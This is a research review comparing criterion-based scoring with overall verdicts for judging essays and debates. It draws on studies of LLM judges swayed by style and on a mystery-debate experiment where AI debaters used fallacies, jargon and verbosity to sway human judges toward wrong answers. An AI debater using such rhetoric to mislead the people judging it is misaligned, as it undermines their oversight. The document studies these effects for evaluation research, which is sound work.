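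Each result from comparing texts combines many decisions, so high reliability does not prove that comparing texts is better than marking them. Averaging ordinary marks also raises reliability. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was .58, but the average of all 17 reached .96. By the standard formula for combining raters, averaging three professors' grades would have given a reliability of about .80.

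It is also unclear how much length influences comparative judgement. Bouwer and colleagues had the pupils' texts typed and corrected the spelling and punctuation, but the texts still differed in length. If every assessor favours longer texts, more comparisons will not remove that preference. For example, if length adds 0.5 to a text's apparent score, the text will beat an equally good shorter one about 62 per cent of the time, and the model's estimate of the longer text's quality will include the extra 0.5. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues may have preferred longer texts, since their choices were partly associated with length.

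Some evidence suggests that handwriting, another aspect of presentation, affects comparisons. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that language models agreed with human assessors on about 80 per cent of comparisons, while human assessors agreed with one another on about 85 per cent. The company attributes all the large disagreements so far to human error, mostly handwriting bias. It sells comparative judgement to schools and now recommends that AI make 90 per cent of the decisions, so independent researchers would need to confirm its figures. Still, handwriting apparently influenced judges who only had to choose the better essay, even though it adds nothing to an essay's content.

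In comparative judgement, the judge makes only one decision, so there can't be a halo effect between criterion scores. But the impression that would have caused one can still determine the judge's choice.

### Are language models easier to sway when they compare?

Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers in a more distracting style, which reversed far more preferences when judges compared two answers than when they scored each one alone. This suggests that style affects comparisons more than individual scores. The judges were told to assess only how well an answer followed its instructions, so even a single stated criterion did not keep style from affecting the comparison. The result is therefore a reason for caution about comparing texts, whether or not the judge gives an overall verdict.

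Another test by Tripathi and colleagues suggests an explanation. They gave the judges pairs of answers designed to be equal in quality. The judges tended to pick a winner when comparing the answers directly, even though they could declare a tie, but often gave both the same score when scoring each alone. A judge looking for a difference between two equally good answers may find only a difference in style.

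However, a judge that often gives equal scores can also miss real differences. Suppose a plain answer deserves 5.3 out of 7 and a polished one deserves 5.1, but the judge adds a bonus for polish. If the bonus is 0.3, a direct comparison wrongly favours the polished answer, while separate whole-number scores give both answers 5 and hide the small bias. If the bonus is only 0.1, the comparison correctly favours the plain answer, but the separate scores are still tied and hide the small difference in quality.

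A debate judge has to read both sides to assess a rebuttal, but the models in these experiments were easier to sway when they saw both answers together. One possible compromise is to show the judge both speeches and ask for a score for each, without asking which is better. Tripathi and colleagues did not test this, because their judges saw only one answer at a time when scoring.

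## What has been shown for debates?

A judge who scores a debate on separate criteria needs criteria that suit arguments. Most of the essay rubrics described earlier had no separate score for reasoning, but researchers who study arguments have worked out what a rubric for them could include.

### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) drew on theories of argument going back to Aristotle and divided the quality of an argument into three main parts. The table combines the definitions in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020). In the 2026 paper, language models compare arguments on each part.

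| Main quality | What it measures | More specific qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Whether the premises support the conclusion | Premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | Whether the argument persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | Whether the argument helps to resolve the disagreement | Being acceptable to raise, relevant to reaching agreement, and sufficient in its treatment of both sides |

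The long answer in the speed-limit example could score well for effectiveness, but it should score poorly for cogency because its premises are not sufficient for its conclusion. It should also score poorly for reasonableness because it does not answer the objection from the neighbouring towns.

This scheme counts persuasiveness as part of quality, so a judge who uses it to give an overall score is supposed to reward rhetoric, much as World Schools judges reward style.

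*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* reports that experts' scores for overall quality correlated most strongly with their scores for the three main qualities, so overall quality reflected logic and dialectic as well as rhetoric. The three experts, who also wrote the original study, read 320 posts from online debate portals, 20 on each of 16 controversial topics. They scored every post they considered an argument from 1 to 3 for overall quality and for each of the 14 qualities in the table. Because the same experts gave all the scores, a halo effect may have strengthened these correlations.

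The experts agreed more about overall quality than about any separate quality. Their agreement ranged from .26 for emotional appeal to .51 for overall quality, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. By contrast, the convention raters described by Arkes and colleagues agreed more when they used separate criteria. The result from three experts using a three-point scale is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but it is a reason not to assume that separate criteria always make judges of arguments more consistent.

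Other ratings followed rhetoric more closely. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) mentions a comparison on 100 arguments in which quality ratings correlated most with effectiveness. A later study found the same pattern in a computer model's predictions for the whole collection. This fits the worry that overall ratings reward persuasion, but it does not prove that style swayed the raters. Effectiveness includes clarity, and soundness often makes an argument more persuasive.

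Scoring all these qualities takes a lot of work. For a collection of 5,285 arguments, *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) reduced the scheme to four scores, one for overall quality and one for each of the three main qualities. It turned the more specific qualities into questions to guide the raters. A debate judge could likewise use criteria as points to consider rather than scores to add up.

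### Language models as judges of speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues tested how well language models rate longer arguments. They took 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, averaging about 614 words, from an earlier evaluation of Project Debater, IBM's automatic debating system. Expert human debaters had given 152 of them, and six automatic systems, including Project Debater, had produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

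The researchers gave the same task to 23 models. Some agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with one another, but models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. Asking the models to justify their scores slightly improved agreement for most of the larger models and reduced it for some of the smaller ones.

The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to computer-generated speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches written by people an average of about 4, close to the human ratings. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The gap was smaller for speeches that a program had assembled from arguments written by people.

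This difference may come from how much credit the judges gave for fluency. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's speeches may flow better but argue less well, while the assembled speeches may have stronger arguments but be harder to follow. If so, people may have scored fluent speeches with weak arguments higher than the strong models did. The researchers also offer other explanations, that strong models may exaggerate the differences between good and bad sources and that averaging 15 human ratings smooths out extreme opinions.

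The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five of the best judges, each from a different family of models, rated these speeches higher on average than the human experts' speeches. An analysis of one judge's explanations found that it described GPT-4.1's speeches as the clearest and most coherent. No people rated the new speeches, so we don't know whether people would have shared this preference, or how much of it came from polish rather than better arguments.

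The benchmark tests overall marks for speeches that get no reply, so it does not show how well a model can judge a rebuttal. The topics also have no known correct answers to check the marks against.

### Debates about mysteries with known culprits

The Brown University experiment by Liu and colleagues tested overall verdicts on whole debates with known answers. In each debate, about one of four short detective stories, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the events, made its accusation and then rebutted the other side's case. The 369 participants in the final analysis each read one debate, without seeing the original story, and chose the side they thought had accused the real culprit. A correct answer earned an extra 50 cents.

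Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical intervention:

- **Anchoring:** the side kept returning to one fact from its opening as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Verbosity:** it added a second supporting reason and more detail.
- **Fallacy:** it used one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a straw man.
- **Jargon:** it described ordinary facts in legal or technical language.

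The researchers applied each intervention to each side and wrote two versions of every combination, which gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. They kept the other side's speeches the same. Because the side with the intervention was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, they could separate the effect of the intervention from the advantage of being right.

To estimate the effect, they let P be the chance that a participant chose the first speaker's side. They set X to 1 if the first side used the intervention, −1 if the second side did and 0 in a plain debate, then fitted the equation

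log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βX

The best fit was α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. By this equation, 69.3 per cent of people would choose the first side when it used an intervention, and 52.0 per cent would when the second side used one. The reported shift towards the side with the intervention is half the difference between these figures, or 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The participants' actual choices fit this description less neatly:

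| Debate | Participants | Chose the first side |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% |
| First side used an intervention | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second side used an intervention | 149 | 49.7% |

The first side did best in the plain debates, where neither side used an intervention. If an intervention helped whichever side used it, the first side's result in these debates should have fallen between its results in the other two conditions. Few people read the plain debates, so this may be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that moving an intervention from one side to the other changed verdicts, but it is less clear how much a side gained over speaking plainly.

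No single intervention had a statistically significant effect:

| Intervention | Shift (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, and the researchers found no evidence that they differed. But the combined figure mixes the effect of style with the effects of more content and worse reasoning. The verbose side gave an extra reason with supporting facts, which a judge could fairly count in its favour, and the fallacies changed the reasoning itself. Adding jargon came closest to changing only the style, but its effect on its own was uncertain.

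### What the participants noticed

Participants chose the right side only about 52 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Only 30 per cent later identified the side with the intervention, and they had chosen that side less often than the other participants had (48 against 63 per cent). This suggests that noticing rhetoric may protect a judge, although people who noticed it may have read more carefully. Nearly half of those who read a plain debate also reported bias.

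Accuracy was 63 per cent when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was always the same for a given story, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

The participants' explanations give a hint of what might happen if a rubric directed judges towards evidence. People who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Most of this advantage came from one story about a stolen necklace, where the figures were 85 and 25 per cent. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

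Attention to physical evidence did not seem to protect people from rhetoric. In the debates with an intervention, 31 of the 45 people who relied on such evidence chose the side that used the intervention. Only two of the eight people who relied mainly on inconsistencies in the case did so. These groups are small and the participants chose their own approach, so the figures can suggest criteria worth testing but can't show that those criteria would work.

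### The rubric that every debate passed

Before any participant read the debates, an LLM judge scored both sides on a rubric that Liu and colleagues adapted from Public Forum, an American debating format. The rubric had six criteria, each worth up to 5 points: written clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. A debate passed only if each side scored at least 27 out of 30. If a debate failed, the researchers used the judge's feedback to regenerate it until it passed.

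All the debates with interventions therefore passed, including 16 in which the researchers had deliberately made one side argue fallaciously. The debates scored highly on the rubric but still contained rhetoric that could influence people. The rubric even rewarded some of this rhetoric, because its criterion for written clarity included a fluent and confident tone. High scores on some criteria could also offset low scores on others, so a side with full marks on the other five criteria could pass with only 2 out of 5 for argumentation.

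The rubric only screened the debates, so this does not show that it would have picked the wrong winners. A pass means only that both sides scored between 27 and 30, and either side could have scored higher. If the side with the intervention had the lower total, a verdict based on points could have been better than the participants' verdicts.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect on LLM judges. Six models judged every debate, and the researchers kept a version with an intervention only if at least one model switched to the side using it and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated another. The 8.6-point shift therefore describes rhetoric chosen because it had already influenced a judge, and ordinary jargon or wordiness may well have a smaller effect.

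Training AI debaters would also select for whatever wins, so a test with selected rhetoric may be realistic. However, Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tactics to use and did not test whether debaters would learn those tactics through training.

They suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding who won. They did not test this procedure.

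### Ranked criteria in a judge's instructions

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, gave LLM judges instructions much like those that Liu and colleagues later proposed. They mainly studied whether debaters overestimate their chances of winning. Ten language models held 60 debates on six policy questions, and a panel of six judges (two copies each of three models) decided who won.

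The instructions list three tasks in order of importance:

1. Find each point on which the sides directly disagree, quote both sides, assess their logic, evidence and rebuttals, and decide who won that point.
2. Identify each side's main arguments and decide how much they matter to the question.
3. Look for contradictions and for arguments that the other side left unanswered.

The judges also had to ignore presentation and be highly sceptical of causal claims based only on correlation. A judge who followed these instructions in the speed-limit debate would have good reason to question the long answer. The first task also requires the judge to compare what the two sides said, so it avoids scoring a rebuttal in isolation.

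The instructions combined criteria with an overall verdict. Judges wrote an analysis, named a winner and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, but did not score each criterion. The side with the higher total confidence across the panel won the debate. The tasks were in order of importance, but a side did not have to win any particular task to win the debate. The instructions did not specify how much an advantage on a less important task could make up for losing on a more important one.

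Even with detailed instructions, the panel was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates. One judge dissented in 11 debates, two dissented in 19, and the panel split evenly in 7. The side opposing the proposal won 71.7 per cent of the debates, even though the researchers had tried to write balanced questions and had the models argue each side about equally often.

Prasad and Nguyen considered the panel too unreliable to use for their main findings. Its verdicts might reflect a bias, or the opposing side may have had the easier case, and there was no known answer to check them against. They did not try the same judges without the criteria, so the study can't show whether the criteria improved the verdicts. It also can't show whether the judges obeyed the instruction to ignore presentation.

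### When criteria and win rates disagree

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used both separate criteria and overall verdicts to study whether language models argue better for positions they hold. To find out what four models believed, they asked each one the same contentious questions, including moral ones, several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently.

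The models then debated one another, arguing sometimes for their own position and sometimes against it. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each debate and chose a winner. All four debaters had higher ratings, based on their wins and losses, when they argued for their own position.

For the second measure, GPT-5-chat compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own position and one against it. It chose between them separately on four criteria: relevance to the issue, clarity, support from evidence, and whether the argument attacked the other side or defended its own. This time, it tended to favour the arguments against the model's own position. It rated them clearer and more relevant for all four debaters. It also found that they gave more evidence and examples.

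Models won more often when they argued for their own position, but scored higher on the separate criteria when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position you don't hold takes more effort and may lead to more elaborate arguments, which judges rate more highly. They base this on research about people who lie, and caution that it may not apply to language models.

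The disagreement does not prove that criteria and overall verdicts produce different results, because the judges were different models, and one read whole debates while the other read single arguments. The last criterion also describes a strategy, and an argument is not better just because it attacks more.

The judge's own opinions may explain part of the gap. In debates where both sides wrote each round's speech at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each question 24 times and chose the same position 84.5 per cent of the time on average, even though the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues think the model's existing beliefs strongly influenced these verdicts. If the judge often shared the debaters' beliefs, debaters would win more often when arguing for their own position, even if their arguments were no better. Comparing arguments on clarity or evidence might reduce this influence,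 but could also reward elaborate writing. Since the questions had no known answers, we can't tell from this study which measure was the better guide.

### The missing comparison

None of these researchers had some judges score separate criteria and others give an overall verdict on the same debates, and then checked both methods against known answers. Liu and colleagues had known answers, but all their participants gave overall verdicts. The other studies had no known answers.

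Liu and colleagues have released their 68 debates, so other researchers could use them for this comparison. One group would choose a winner directly. Another would first score evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, then use a rule fixed in advance to turn those scores into a winner. The researchers could then compare how often each group was right and how far each shifted towards the side with the intervention.

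The experiment would have to be much larger than the original, because a study of a few hundred people could easily miss a useful improvement. The interval around the shift of 8.6 points implies a standard error of about 2.9 points with 369 participants. If an overall verdict produced the same shift and separate criteria eliminated it, the experiment would need roughly 650 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. If the criteria only halved the shift, it would need about 2,600 in each group.
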